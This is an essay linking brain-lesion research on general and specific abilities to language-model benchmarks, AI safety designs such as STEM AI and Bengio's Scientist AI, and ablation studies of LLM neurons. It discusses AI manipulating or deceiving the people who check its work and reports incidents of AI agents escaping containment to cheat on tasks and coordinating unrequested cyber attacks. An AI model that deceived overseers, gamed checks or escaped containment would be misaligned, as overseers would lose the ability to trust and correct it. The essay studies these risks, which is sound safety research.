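Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations between test scores could arise without a capacity that every test draws on. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small components, people vary independently in each one, and every test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests will then share about 250 components, half of what each one uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though no component is used in every test. The first test also uses about 250 components that the second does not, so an injury confined to those would impair performance on the first test but not the second.

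According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

| Explanation | Why scores correlate | What a local lesion should do |
|---|---|---|
| One common cause | A single capacity contributes to every test | Lower every score if it damages that capacity, and perhaps only one score if it does not |
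| Overlapping processes | Tests share some of their components | Lower the scores on whichever tests use the damaged components |
| Mutual help | Each ability helped the others to develop | Spread to other abilities if they still support one another in adults, and otherwise stay local |

All of these theories can reproduce the correlations, so Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, propose using brain lesions to choose between them. They conclude that damage to one area of the cortex causes "local, not global" deficits. On their reading, this counts against mutualism and most theories based on networks or overlapping processes, because under those theories a loss in one ability should also weaken the others that correlate with it. That leaves theories with a general factor alongside specific abilities, and possibly one version of Thomson's.

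Their argument is strongest against theories in which adult abilities continually support one another. A mutualist could reply that this support occurs in childhood and that adults keep the benefit, as S.A. kept the reasoning ability that language had helped him develop.

Other researchers also describe the lesion evidence differently. *Mapping correlated neurological deficits after stroke* reports that behaviours which share operations tend to fail together after a stroke, and that local damage can disturb brain function over a wide area. The location of the damage may explain some of the disagreement. Center for BrainHealth's *Focal brain lesions cause widespread disruption of the modular organization* summarises a comparison of 35 patients with 24 healthy people. Damage to regions that connect different networks had widespread effects on communication in the brain, while damage to regions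 that link areas within one network had more local effects. The researchers measured brain connectivity, not test scores, but the result is a reason not to expect all lesions to have similar effects.

### Damage to the shared capacity itself

If a common cause exists somewhere in the brain, damaging it should make people worse at almost everything. For a long time, researchers looked for it in the frontal lobes and got confusing results. *Hebb and Cattell* describes the psychologist Donald Hebb's tests of four patients after surgeons had removed their left frontal lobes to treat epilepsy. None seemed to have lost IQ, but only one had taken a test before the operation.

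An IQ score is a poor measure of what a person has lost after brain damage. Zaidel (2007), in *Overall intelligence and localized brain damage*, points out that good results on several subtests can make up for a bad result on one or two, so the total can hide a real loss. *Binet's Error* describes another explanation, from the neuroscientist John Duncan. IQ tests mix fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person already has. Duncan thinks frontal damage mainly affects fluid intelligence.

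He also studied a failure called goal neglect. In one task, people watch pairs of letters and digits flash past. They must read out only the letters on one side and switch sides when they see a cue. Patients with major frontal damage may understand and remember these rules but still not follow them.

Duncan attributes fluid intelligence to the multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become active during many kinds of difficult task. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* suggests that these regions put together the steps of whatever a person is doing. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, tested the link between the network and fluid intelligence in 80 patients with damage to limited areas of the cortex. Damage to these regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence,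 but damage elsewhere did not. Comparing frontal patients with other patients would have missed this, because the network covers only parts of the frontal lobes and extends beyond them.

Some language areas lie beside the network, so language loss might still have been responsible. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tested this with the same 80 patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*.

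1. They estimated how well each patient would have done before the injury, using age and a reading test of crystallised intelligence. The formula came from 33 healthy people.
2. They subtracted this estimate from the patient's actual scores on two sets of puzzles, one with shapes and one with letters.
3. They laid each lesion over two brain maps, one showing where 63 healthy people had responded to a demanding spatial memory task, and the other where 220 had responded to sentences. Damage counted for more in places where more of the healthy people had shown activity.

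| Measure | Correlation with multiple-demand damage | Correlation with language-area damage |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid intelligence | −0.30 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Naming words that begin with a given letter, adjusted for fluid intelligence | 0.17 (not significant) | −0.28 |

A negative correlation means that more damage went with a worse result. The pattern is a double dissociation between two networks across a group of patients, which supports Fedorenko and colleagues' view that language and reasoning depend on neighbouring but different tissue. But the effects are modest. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence patients lost. Woolgar and colleagues also left out anyone with obvious aphasia, so the study does not show what happens to people who have lost the meanings of words.

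The capacity that seems to serve the widest range of tasks is therefore partly localised. A person can lose some of it and still be fluent with words, much as PS could no longer recognise faces but still knew names, though losing this capacity affects more tasks. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises studies by María Roca and colleagues of people with frontal lesions, Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia. These patients did badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, but the deficit disappeared once the researchers adjusted for lower fluid intelligence. Their difficulty with multitasking remained, so frontal damage affects more than fluid intelligence.

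Results for verbal fluency conflict. Roca's group usually found that fluid intelligence explained the deficit, but *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that frontal patients still produced fewer words than healthy people after adjustment for fluid intelligence.

Baldo and colleagues' aphasic patients sorted cards badly. If Fedorenko and colleagues are right that the cause was damage next to the language areas, that damage was probably in the multiple-demand network.

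### Maps of separate abilities with and without *g*

Maps of the brain damage associated with poor memory and with poor language often overlap. Memory and language might both depend on the shared tissue, or damage there might only lower *g*, which then lowers both scores.

In *Cognition disconnected*, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these possibilities apart using data from 473 patients who had suffered localised brain damage as adults. Each patient had taken at least two-thirds of a set of 23 tests, and the researchers used the scores to build two statistical models. In the first, a patient's score for language, memory, visuospatial ability or processing speed included whatever that ability shared with the others. The second separated out a general factor, leaving scores for the specific abilities that were uncorrelated with it and with one another.

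They then mapped the damage associated with each score. The maps of different abilities resembled one another significantly less in the second model. This was true of maps of the damage's location (*P* = 0.010), and of maps estimating the connections and maps estimating the wider networks that each lesion had disrupted (*P* = 0.003 for both).

Two of the patients had low visuospatial scores in the first model, and a clinician with only those scores would have concluded that they had lost the same ability. In the second model, the patient with damage on the right side of the brain had average *g* and a specific visuospatial problem, while the patient with damage on the left had low *g* and intact visuospatial ability.

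Some of the change in the maps follows from the method, since scores that a model has forced to be uncorrelated tend to produce less similar maps. The regions the maps identified are better evidence. The map for verbal memory covered a broad area on the left side of the brain when *g* was included, but removing *g* shrank it to the inner part of the left temporal lobe and the area just below, a region that neurologists have for decades associated with forming new memories. Adjusting only for age or lesion size did not separate the maps in the same way.

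The study is less informative about what *g* is. Sozer and colleagues linked it mostly to the left side of the brain, especially around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. That suggests a contribution from language, though about half of their tests were visual. Earlier studies had pointed to several different places, but *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* argues that some of them used tests that do not really measure fluid intelligence. Sozer and colleagues' battery also included general knowledge and naming, so their *g* is broader than what Duncan's puzzles measure. If *g* were a common cause of performance across tests, it ought to be easier to locate. But the maps support the idea that abilities can correlate across people and still depend on partly different tissue.

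### The general factor in AI benchmarks

Language models show an even stronger general factor than people do. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Krakauer analysed 19 models and five benchmarks and found that a single dimension accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the figure was 79% for 96 versions of recent models and 12 benchmarks on a July 2026 leaderboard.

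Dimensions beyond the first exist but account for much less of the variation. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Wherever the scores were complete, two dimensions accounted for more than 90% of the variation, and the second divided the benchmarks by subject. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions an analysis whose author called the second dimension "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

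The first dimension is probably large mainly because developers make models bigger and train them on more data, which improves nearly everything at once. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor appears to be a stand-in for model size. Zhu reports that controlling for size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. People have no equivalent to this variation in size, because nobody is born with a hundred times as many brain cells as someone else.

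Companies seldom publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. This reduced the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no reduction. In Krakauer's data, a similar adjustment reduced the first dimension's share from 90% to 77%. Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened when models trained to reason at length arrived in late 2024, but only four models from that period had complete scores.

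A general factor therefore remains after these adjustments, but it still does not show that any one model's abilities are inseparable. Krakauer notes that models are nothing like a random sample of a population. Their developers train them on overlapping text, build each one to improve on the last, and tune them to the same benchmarks. Scores can rise together simply because developers wanted them all to rise. The invented models below show how much this matters.

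| Invented model | Chemistry | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 28 |
| Medium | 50 | 52 |
| Large | 70 | 69 |
| Large, with virology left out | 70 | 25 |

Across the first three models, the two scores correlate at more than 0.99. Adding the fourth reduces the correlation to 0.38. The first three scores correlated so closely because nobody had yet tried to make a model that was good at one subject and bad at the other, so the correlation did not rule out the fourth model. Whether such a model is possible depends on what happens inside a network when developers remove virology or never teach it, which other models' scores do not show. A weak general factor would be just as inconclusive, since it might mean only that companies had begun to specialise.

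A model's high overall score can also hide a large gap in its abilities. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models and 11 people a test in which they search for tokens hidden in boxes. People made mistakes mainly because they forgot where they had looked, and they scored 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their moves. Even with that record, several models scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.63 in one picture condition and 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words, so its problem was evidently with the picture and not with planning the search.

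### What removing a capacity can achieve

The lesion researchers do not discuss AI systems built to lack an ability, but their results suggest that some gaps will be much easier to create than others. The patient IH lost most of his knowledge of words and things but could still discover all six rules in a card-sorting test. Specific knowledge can disappear while the capacity to solve new problems remains, which is encouraging for a developer who wants a capable model without knowledge of virology.

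The same method will not work on the general capacity. Damage to the multiple-demand network makes people worse at both shape and letter puzzles, and we have no reason to expect it to spare reasoning about bridges while abolishing reasoning about how to deceive a bridge inspector. Both tasks require someone to hold a goal in mind, break it into steps and notice when a step has failed. A developer who removed that capacity from a model would therefore remove its ability to do engineering as well as its ability to manipulate people. If the developer kept the capacity and removed much of what the model knows about people instead, the model could still apply its general reasoning to any information about them that remained or that it was given later.

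Cutting one task's connection to a shared capacity might disable that task and spare the others, which removing the capacity cannot do. This may have happened to S.A., if grammar and arithmetic once shared a mechanism that he can now use only for arithmetic. Doing this deliberately in a language model looks difficult, because the model receives information about both the bridge and the inspector as text, through the same input.

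## Social understanding and initiative, which some AI designs would leave out

Several AI safety researchers have proposed AI systems that would understand a technical subject but not the people who check their work. Others would let an AI understand people but give it no goals of its own. Some people lack similar abilities, and their cases give some idea of what else such systems might lack. The studies of these people were not about AI, so each comparison between a human case and an AI design is an inference.

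### Keeping an AI ignorant of people

One early proposal is the behaviorist genie. In this field, a genie is an AI that carries out one order at a time, and "behaviorist" refers to the psychologists who studied behaviour without discussing the mind. To understand its programmers, other AIs or itself, the AI could use only a limited set of simple models of minds that its developers had approved. It could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. The restriction would solve only part of the safety problem, because the AI would still have to interpret orders correctly and accept correction. It might also be hard to enforce. If the AI opened up a new subject every second, nobody could check each one for a hidden model of a person.

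In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant explain why an AI's ignorance of people might be useful. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and people check the design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about what people find convincing, a design that looks good probably is good. But if the AI has learned to predict what people approve of, the design may look good only for that reason. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers, and whose mark then reflects skill at exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

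Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is that a minor programming error could have terrible results, because an AI with a good psychological model of people needs only a small change to become one that manipulates them. If an error reversed the sign of an AI's objective, for example, it would be much better for that objective to concern abstract puzzles than human preferences. They also worry that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

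Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, described a more specific design called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to inspect its internal workings and check that it was not considering anything else. Such a model might help cure major illnesses while being much less able to trick anyone. Hubinger points out that it could still build a second model that considered other things. The STEM model would also be useless for research on making AI safe for people, because that requires thinking about people. The world might therefore gain powerful technology, and the means to build more dangerous AI, without learning how to control the results.

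The main objection to all these designs is that they make oversight harder. When people supervise an AI's reasoning and correct it, the AI is likely to learn about people from the corrections. Developers who want to keep it ignorant of people would have to give up much of that supervision, which might make the AI safer than ignorance would.

An AI that knows nothing about people could also harm them without any sign that something was wrong. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that written specifications usually leave out things people care about. An AI that understood its users could fill in some of the gaps, but one that did not might design a station that no wheelchair user could enter, because nobody had mentioned wheelchairs. Complete ignorance of people may not be possible. A transit system is for people, so the task itself contains information about them, and even an abstract puzzle reveals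 something about its designer.

### Trouble spotting cheats

R.M. was 25 when a bicycle accident in 1974 damaged the underside of his frontal lobes and the front of both temporal lobes. The damage also cut off the main input to both amygdalae, small structures important for emotion. In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange*, Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) tested how well he could tell when someone had broken a rule.

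One type of rule described a bargain, for example that anyone who borrows a car has to refill its tank. R.M. saw one side of four cards, each about a different person. One side of each card showed whether the person had borrowed the car, and the other showed whether they had filled the tank. He had to choose the cards that could reveal a cheat, which were the one showing that a person had borrowed the car and the one showing that a person had not filled the tank. Other rules had the same logical form but were about safety, such as wearing a mask when working with toxic chemicals.

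| Correct answers | R.M. | R.B. | B.G. | 37 healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargains | 39% | 83% | 100% | 70% |
| Safety precautions | 70% | 85% | 100% | 71% |

R.B. and B.G. had damage in some of the same areas as R.M., and R.B. had lost more tissue, so the size of the injury does not explain R.M.'s result. Difficulty does not explain it either, because healthy people found the two kinds of rule equally hard, and the problems R.M. got wrong were not the ones they found hardest.

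R.M.'s scores differed by 31 percentage points. Among healthy people the average difference was 1 point, with a standard deviation of 11.5, so his was 2.6 standard deviations above average. Even with Crawford and Howell's correction for the size of the comparison group, fewer than 1 healthy person in 100 would have a gap that large in the same direction. But Stone and colleagues had no patient with the opposite pattern, and they say that finding one would greatly strengthen their case.

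His loss was less selective outside this test. He had severe amnesia for events before the accident, and he was worse than the other two patients at noticing when a character in a story had said something awkward. He also had trouble recognising which words refer to the mind, such as "know" and "imagine", but no trouble with words for the body. His family said he did not realise when someone was taking advantage of him. But he volunteered at a local hospital five days a week, and his coworkers knew and liked him.

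R.M.'s case is only weak evidence that general reasoning cannot replace a missing social ability. His IQ was in the normal range, and he could solve a problem about masks but not a logically identical one about borrowing a car. But healthy people also do badly on these problems when the rule is about neither bargains nor safety. They were right less than 35% of the time on rules such as "If a person has arthritis, then that person must be over 40 years old." R.M. scored a similar 39% on bargains, so he may have been reasoning about them as most people reason about arthritis. An AI that is good at formal logic would solve all three kinds of problem without needing a special ability to detect cheats.

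R.M.'s case is also a poor match for what the designers of a STEM AI want, which is a system that is bad at deceiving people. He had instead become easier to deceive, and an AI with a similar gap might do dangerous work for anyone who gave it a false but plausible reason.

### Planning without much theory of mind

A man called B.M. is a closer match. *Dissociation between 'theory of mind' and executive functions* (Fine, Lumsden and Blair, 2001) describes him as a 32-year-old former caterer with an IQ of 103. His left amygdala had been abnormal since birth or early childhood, so his difficulty was probably developmental. His mother remembered him preferring to be alone as a child and showing little imaginative play.

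Fine and colleagues gave him 10 tests of theory of mind and 16 of executive functions, the abilities people use to plan, switch between rules and stop themselves from responding out of habit.

| Test | B.M. | Average for healthy men |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining cartoons that depend on what a character thinks | 1 of 10 | 5.8 |
| Explaining cartoons that do not | 9 of 10 | 8.3 |
| Understanding sarcasm | 5 of 24 | 22.3 |
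| Understanding metaphors | 23 of 24 | 23.8 |
| Tower of London, a planning puzzle | 25 | 26.6 |

B.M. took sarcastic remarks literally whenever he misunderstood them, but he scored in the normal range or above on all 16 executive tests. This result bears on the psychologist Josef Perner's argument that executive functions depend on theory of mind. In Perner's view, a person can't plan without representing their own intentions, or resist a habit without knowing that it is the wrong response. If Perner were right, an AI that could not represent minds, including its own, would probably be bad at planning.

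B.M.'s results count against that argument but do not refute it. He passed both of the simplest tests, which involve working out what one person falsely believes, but failed all three that involve working out what one person thinks another person thinks. So he may have had enough theory of mind for planning. J.S., whom Fine and colleagues also mention, provides evidence of the opposite pattern. After frontal lobe damage, he failed some executive tests but performed normally on a theory of mind test that B.M. found difficult.

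The cause of B.M.'s difficulty is uncertain. It could have been damage to the amygdala, undetected damage elsewhere or his isolation as a child. He also had diagnoses of Asperger syndrome and schizophrenia, and was in a high-security hospital after convictions for murder and rape. Fine and colleagues do not link the crimes to his difficulty understanding other minds, and his history is not evidence of how other people with that difficulty behave.

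B.M.'s case makes it more believable that an AI could plan well while understanding people badly. It doesn't show whether such an AI could also be an outstanding engineer, because his planning was about average, and moving the coloured balls in a Tower of London puzzle is far simpler than designing a bridge.

### Reaching the same answer by explicit reasoning

In one of the stories B.M. heard, Simon always lies and Jim has to decide where to look for something. Someone with a good theory of mind might explain that Jim knows Simon lies. Fine and colleagues give an explanation without mentioning anyone's mind, by saying that the thing will be in the opposite place to wherever Simon says. Both explanations lead to the right prediction. B.M. scored 17 out of 24 on this set of stories, while healthy men averaged 22.6. He also did better than most people on an intelligence subtest that asks about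 practical matters and social conventions.

Some autistic people may rely on remembered social rules. These rules can be enough to pass a test of social understanding, but using them may be tiring, and they may fail when a conversation moves quickly or takes an unusual turn. An AI does not get tired and can often take as long as it needs, so explicit rules might work better for it than for a person.

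Theory of mind can also survive injuries that researchers expected to destroy it. Discover's *Rethinking The Brain's Mind Modules?* describes ten people who had their right frontal lobe removed because of a tumour. Their performance on two theory-of-mind tests either did not decline or declined only temporarily. Another man had lost his language to a degenerative disease that severely shrank his left temporal lobe, but he did quite normally on tests adapted to avoid words. Aphasic patients such as S.A. also kept this ability, so it evidently does not depend on any of the regions these people had lost.

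Social understanding also has more than one part. *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour* reports tests of 19 people with degenerative brain disease. Six had a specific problem with the meaning of social concepts, compared with their knowledge of the long-term consequences of social behaviour, and one had the reverse. A single patient is weak evidence for the second half of this double dissociation. But if the two kinds of knowledge are separable, developers could remove an AI's grasp of words such as "tactless" and leave its knowledge of what happens after a tactless remark, which would be the more useful of the two for manipulating someone.

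### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, would leave out initiative. His organisation, LawZero, is building a system called the Scientist AI, which is meant to understand the world without wanting to change it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that he launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In September 2026, Bengio described recent incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* in which AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks and had coordinated cyber attacks that nobody had asked for.

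In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness (its capacity to prefer one outcome to another) and intelligence (its ability to learn and reason). A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. The Scientist AI is meant to have high intelligence, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. Unlike a STEM AI, it would model human behaviour along with everything else.

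The design has three main elements:

1. Developers rewrite the training text so that each claim has a source. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote this at a certain time. However often the claim appears, the system learns more about the people who make it and nothing false about the Earth.
2. A component called the estimator learns to give the probability that a statement is true. Nothing in its training depends on what its answers go on to cause, so it has no opportunity to learn to favour some results over others. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for the effects of what it does.
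3. A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and arguments. It may produce misleading ones, because the estimator judges them before anything else happens.

A prediction can affect what it predicts. If people trust a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. An estimator that took such effects into account might learn to choose self-fulfilling forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore want to train the estimator only on hypothetical questions of the form "How likely would this event be if you were to answer 70%?" They say getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

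LawZero hopes to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's planned action would cause harm. According to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026), a formal safety case now supports this use. But people could still use a system without goals to pursue their own. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a model trained only to predict text can easily become goal-directed once developers add other software or train it further. For example, a program could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what a skilled criminal would do next and carry out each answer. LawZero would restrict access to the system and stop the public from asking how agents would behave, so its safety would depend partly on these restrictions.

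### People who seldom start anything

Damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, can leave a person with almost no initiative. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit, or loss of psychic self-activation. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes people who stay in the same place all day without speaking or starting anything, though prompting can partly and temporarily reverse this. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported eight patients who had inertia and loss of drive but kept their intellectual abilities.

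Someone who does nothing all day may have difficulty forming plans, or may be unable to start thoughts or actions. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* distinguishes these two problems. The main reason to think that people with auto-activation deficit have the second is that they can do much more when someone prompts them. A prompt can get a person started, but it would not restore a lost ability to reason.

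*Disconnecting force from money* compares two tasks. In one, people squeezed a grip as hard as they were told to. In the other, they chose how hard to squeeze and could win different amounts of money depending on their force. As the title indicates, brain damage had broken the usual link between reward and effort.

A failure to start can look like a lack of ability. *The blind men and the elephant* mentions a study in which autistic people listed words. They did worse than others only in the first part of the task, and the difference disappeared when the researchers gave them a starting point. If the researchers had looked only at the total number of words, they might have concluded that autistic people have trouble finding words.

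The case of LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, shows that initiative and planning can also recover separately. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, report that he spent 15 days in a coma after a heroin overdose. When he woke, he spoke and acted only when prompted, and when asked, he said his mind felt completely empty. Three years later he was choosing films to watch, going shopping regularly and dreaming again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75% since they were first assessed, 15 months after the overdose, but his planning had hardly improved. He found only three categories in a card-sorting test, where five is typical, and still depended on other people for complicated activities.

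LD therefore regained much of his initiative without regaining his ability to plan. Riveros and colleagues cite another patient who had the behavioural disorder but no planning problem, and a third who had a planning problem but no loss of self-activation. These cases form a double dissociation, but very few such patients exist, and the two problems often occur together. LD's injury was widespread, and he had severe movement problems that may have hidden some of his initiative.

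### Whether lacking initiative means lacking goals

Auto-activation deficit is the nearest human parallel to the Scientist AI, but people with it may still have goals. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with a related condition, adynamia, who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do but lack the drive to begin. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* similarly treats motivation as a separate function that connects emotion with action. A person can apparently lose that connection and still prefer one outcome to another. The designers of the Scientist AI want it to have no such preferences. A system that had preferences but seldom acted on them would be less reassuring, because a user's request might be enough to make it start acting on them.

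The patients also still did some things without being prompted. Some of those Laplane and colleagues described had compulsive routines, a few of them highly elaborate, and LD had a mild compulsion to count and check things. An AI without goals might likewise keep useless habits it had picked up in training.

The patients Laplane and colleagues studied had lost initiative but kept their intellectual abilities, and they evidently could not reason themselves into action. This is encouraging for LawZero because it suggests that intelligence does not automatically come with the drive to use it. But a prompt from another person could get the patients to act, at least briefly, and AI systems receive prompts all the time.

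How useful such a system would be depends on the job. Someone with auto-activation deficit might well be able to estimate whether a planned action is dangerous if another person asked. Scientific research also requires someone to notice what is puzzling and decide what to ask next. LD, whose mind felt empty when nobody was talking to him, would have struggled with that even if his planning had been perfect. The Scientist AI's generator would choose what to examine, so it would have to supply some of the initiative that these patients had lost.

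LD also had 26 years of ordinary curiosity and ambition before his overdose, so his case can't show whether a mind that never wanted anything could learn much. Motivation may matter less for an AI, because developers supply its training data, while a child has to go and look at things to learn.

### Lying and Parkinson's disease

A STEM AI would have trouble deceiving people because it would not understand them, and the Scientist AI would have no reason to try. Research on Parkinson's disease is relevant to both ideas. The disease gradually destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward. Doctors have long described people with the disease as unusually honest.

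Abe, Fujii and colleagues (2009), in *Do parkinsonian patients have trouble telling lies?*, tested 32 people with Parkinson's disease and 20 healthy people. Abe describes the procedure in *2009 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*. Participants memorised 48 pictures, then saw them mixed with 48 new ones. Four people on video took turns asking whether they had seen each picture before. Participants had to tell the truth to three of the questioners and always lie to the fourth.

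Abe and colleagues found that people with Parkinson's disease had more trouble lying than healthy people did. The patients who had the most trouble tended to have lower activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The researchers concluded that the patients' apparent honesty has a basis in the brain.

This task measures lying only in a loose sense. The researchers had told everyone to lie, so nobody was tempted to and nobody was really deceived. Participants had to remember which questioner was the exception, recall whether they had seen the picture, and then say the opposite of what came to mind. Someone with weak executive functions would find that difficult even if they could think up a lie to get out of a dinner invitation.

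In *Do Patients With Parkinson's Disease Exhibit Reduced Cheating Behavior?* (2018), Abe, Kawasaki and colleagues accepted that this was an important limitation and gave 32 other people with the disease a real opportunity to cheat. Each person privately guessed whether a star would appear on the left or right of a screen, saw where it appeared, and reported whether the guess had been correct. Anyone who beat the average of earlier participants over 20 trials could win a book token worth about $5.

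| | People with Parkinson's disease | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 32 | 20 |
| Guesses reported as correct | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| People with improbably good results | 1 | 4 |

Honest guessers would average 50%. A score of 15 or more counts as improbably good, but about 2% of honest guessers would reach it by luck, so one such person among 32 is no sign of cheating. The healthy group, however, reported nearly three more correct guesses per person than expected by chance.

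Abe and colleagues suggest that the disease makes rewards less tempting, and that this is separate from the difficulty with lying on request. Their evidence for the separation is that scores on a short test of frontal lobe function did not predict who reported more wins. But almost everyone scored close to the maximum, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. Some participants may simply have been honest, and Abe and colleagues also mention that medication might explain the whole effect, or that people with the disease might avoid cheating to protect their self-respect.

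Whatever the explanation, the loss was not selective. Ponsi, Scattolin and colleagues (2021), in *Human moral decision-making through the lens of Parkinson's disease*, review evidence that the disease also impairs movement, theory of mind, recognizing emotions, learning from rewards and imagining how things might have gone differently. The review also reports that patients who had developed a gambling disorder showed the opposite tendency, scoring higher on questionnaire scales for lying than patients who had not. Such disorders appear to involve too much dopamine activity, to which medication can contribute. The questionnaire evidence is weaker because it does not show whether anyone actually lied, but it suggests that honesty based on a lack of temptation can disappear when rewards become more attractive.

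Ponsi and colleagues say that deciding whether to lie requires both theory of mind and counterfactual thinking, or imagining how things would be if some fact were different. A developer who removed counterfactual thinking from an AI to prevent lying would also make it worse at science, because testing a hypothesis means asking what would happen if it were false. The Scientist AI would need this ability even during training, to answer questions about what would follow if it gave a different answer. Its designers therefore have to leave it much of what lying requires and rely on its having no motive to lie.

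## Whether language models divide along the same lines

B.M. could plan normally although he understood other people badly, and S.A. could do arithmetic after losing most of his grammar. Nobody chose which abilities these men would lose, but researchers can choose which ones to remove from a language model. They can disable a few thousand of its parts, test everything it could do before, and then restore the parts exactly. Several teams did this in 2026, and their results show how closely the divisions between abilities in language models match those in people.

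### How to lesion a language model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a part called attention brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part then processes it. The feed-forward part contains units loosely called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, which depends on the text and affects later layers.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons that matter most to a task and then disrupted them. The team included Evelina Fedorenko, who has argued that language and reasoning depend on separate brain networks. They worked in three steps:

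1. For each task, they used pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.
2. They scored each neuron by multiplying two numbers: the difference between its activations on the two problems, and how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the answer. A neuron scores highly only if it both registers the difference and influences the result. For each task they selected the top 0.1%, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.
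3. They gave the model a different task and replaced the activations of the selected neurons with misleading ones, taken from the other problem in the new task's pair.

Researchers could find the neurons in a language model that matter for addition and disrupt them while the model solves a logic puzzle. If the model doesn't need those neurons for logic, it should still solve the puzzle.

### Four kinds of task

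Han and colleagues used 46 tasks from four domains, each of which relies mainly on a different network in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Twenty tested formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine were about the physical world, such as whether an iron chain floats, and nine were about people, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models had between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. All came out in 2024 or early 2025, so they are much weaker than today's best models.

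Two tasks from the same domain shared, on average, 12.9% of the neurons on their combined lists, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. If each list had 2,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 460 neurons within a domain and 120 across domains. Two random lists would share only a few, so the domains are largely but not completely separate in these models.

The disruption experiments gave a similar result. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

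| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Neurons shared within the domain | Neurons shared with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

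Formal reasoning accounts for about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs of tasks, so the figure of 25.9 points mostly reflects that domain. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average of 19 points.

Social reasoning, which matters most to anyone who wants an AI that does not understand people, was the hardest to disrupt. The models lost only 7.9 points on social tasks when the researchers disrupted neurons associated with other social tasks, and 3.7 points when they disrupted neurons associated with other domains. The difference was not statistically significant. The loss seems fairly selective, but the models kept most of their social reasoning.

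Even these losses are larger than those developers would cause by removing the neurons, because a neuron that supplies the wrong information does more harm than one that supplies none. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and this time also set the activations to zero.

| Domain | Points lost within the domain with misleading activations | Points lost within the domain with activations set to zero |
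|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 |

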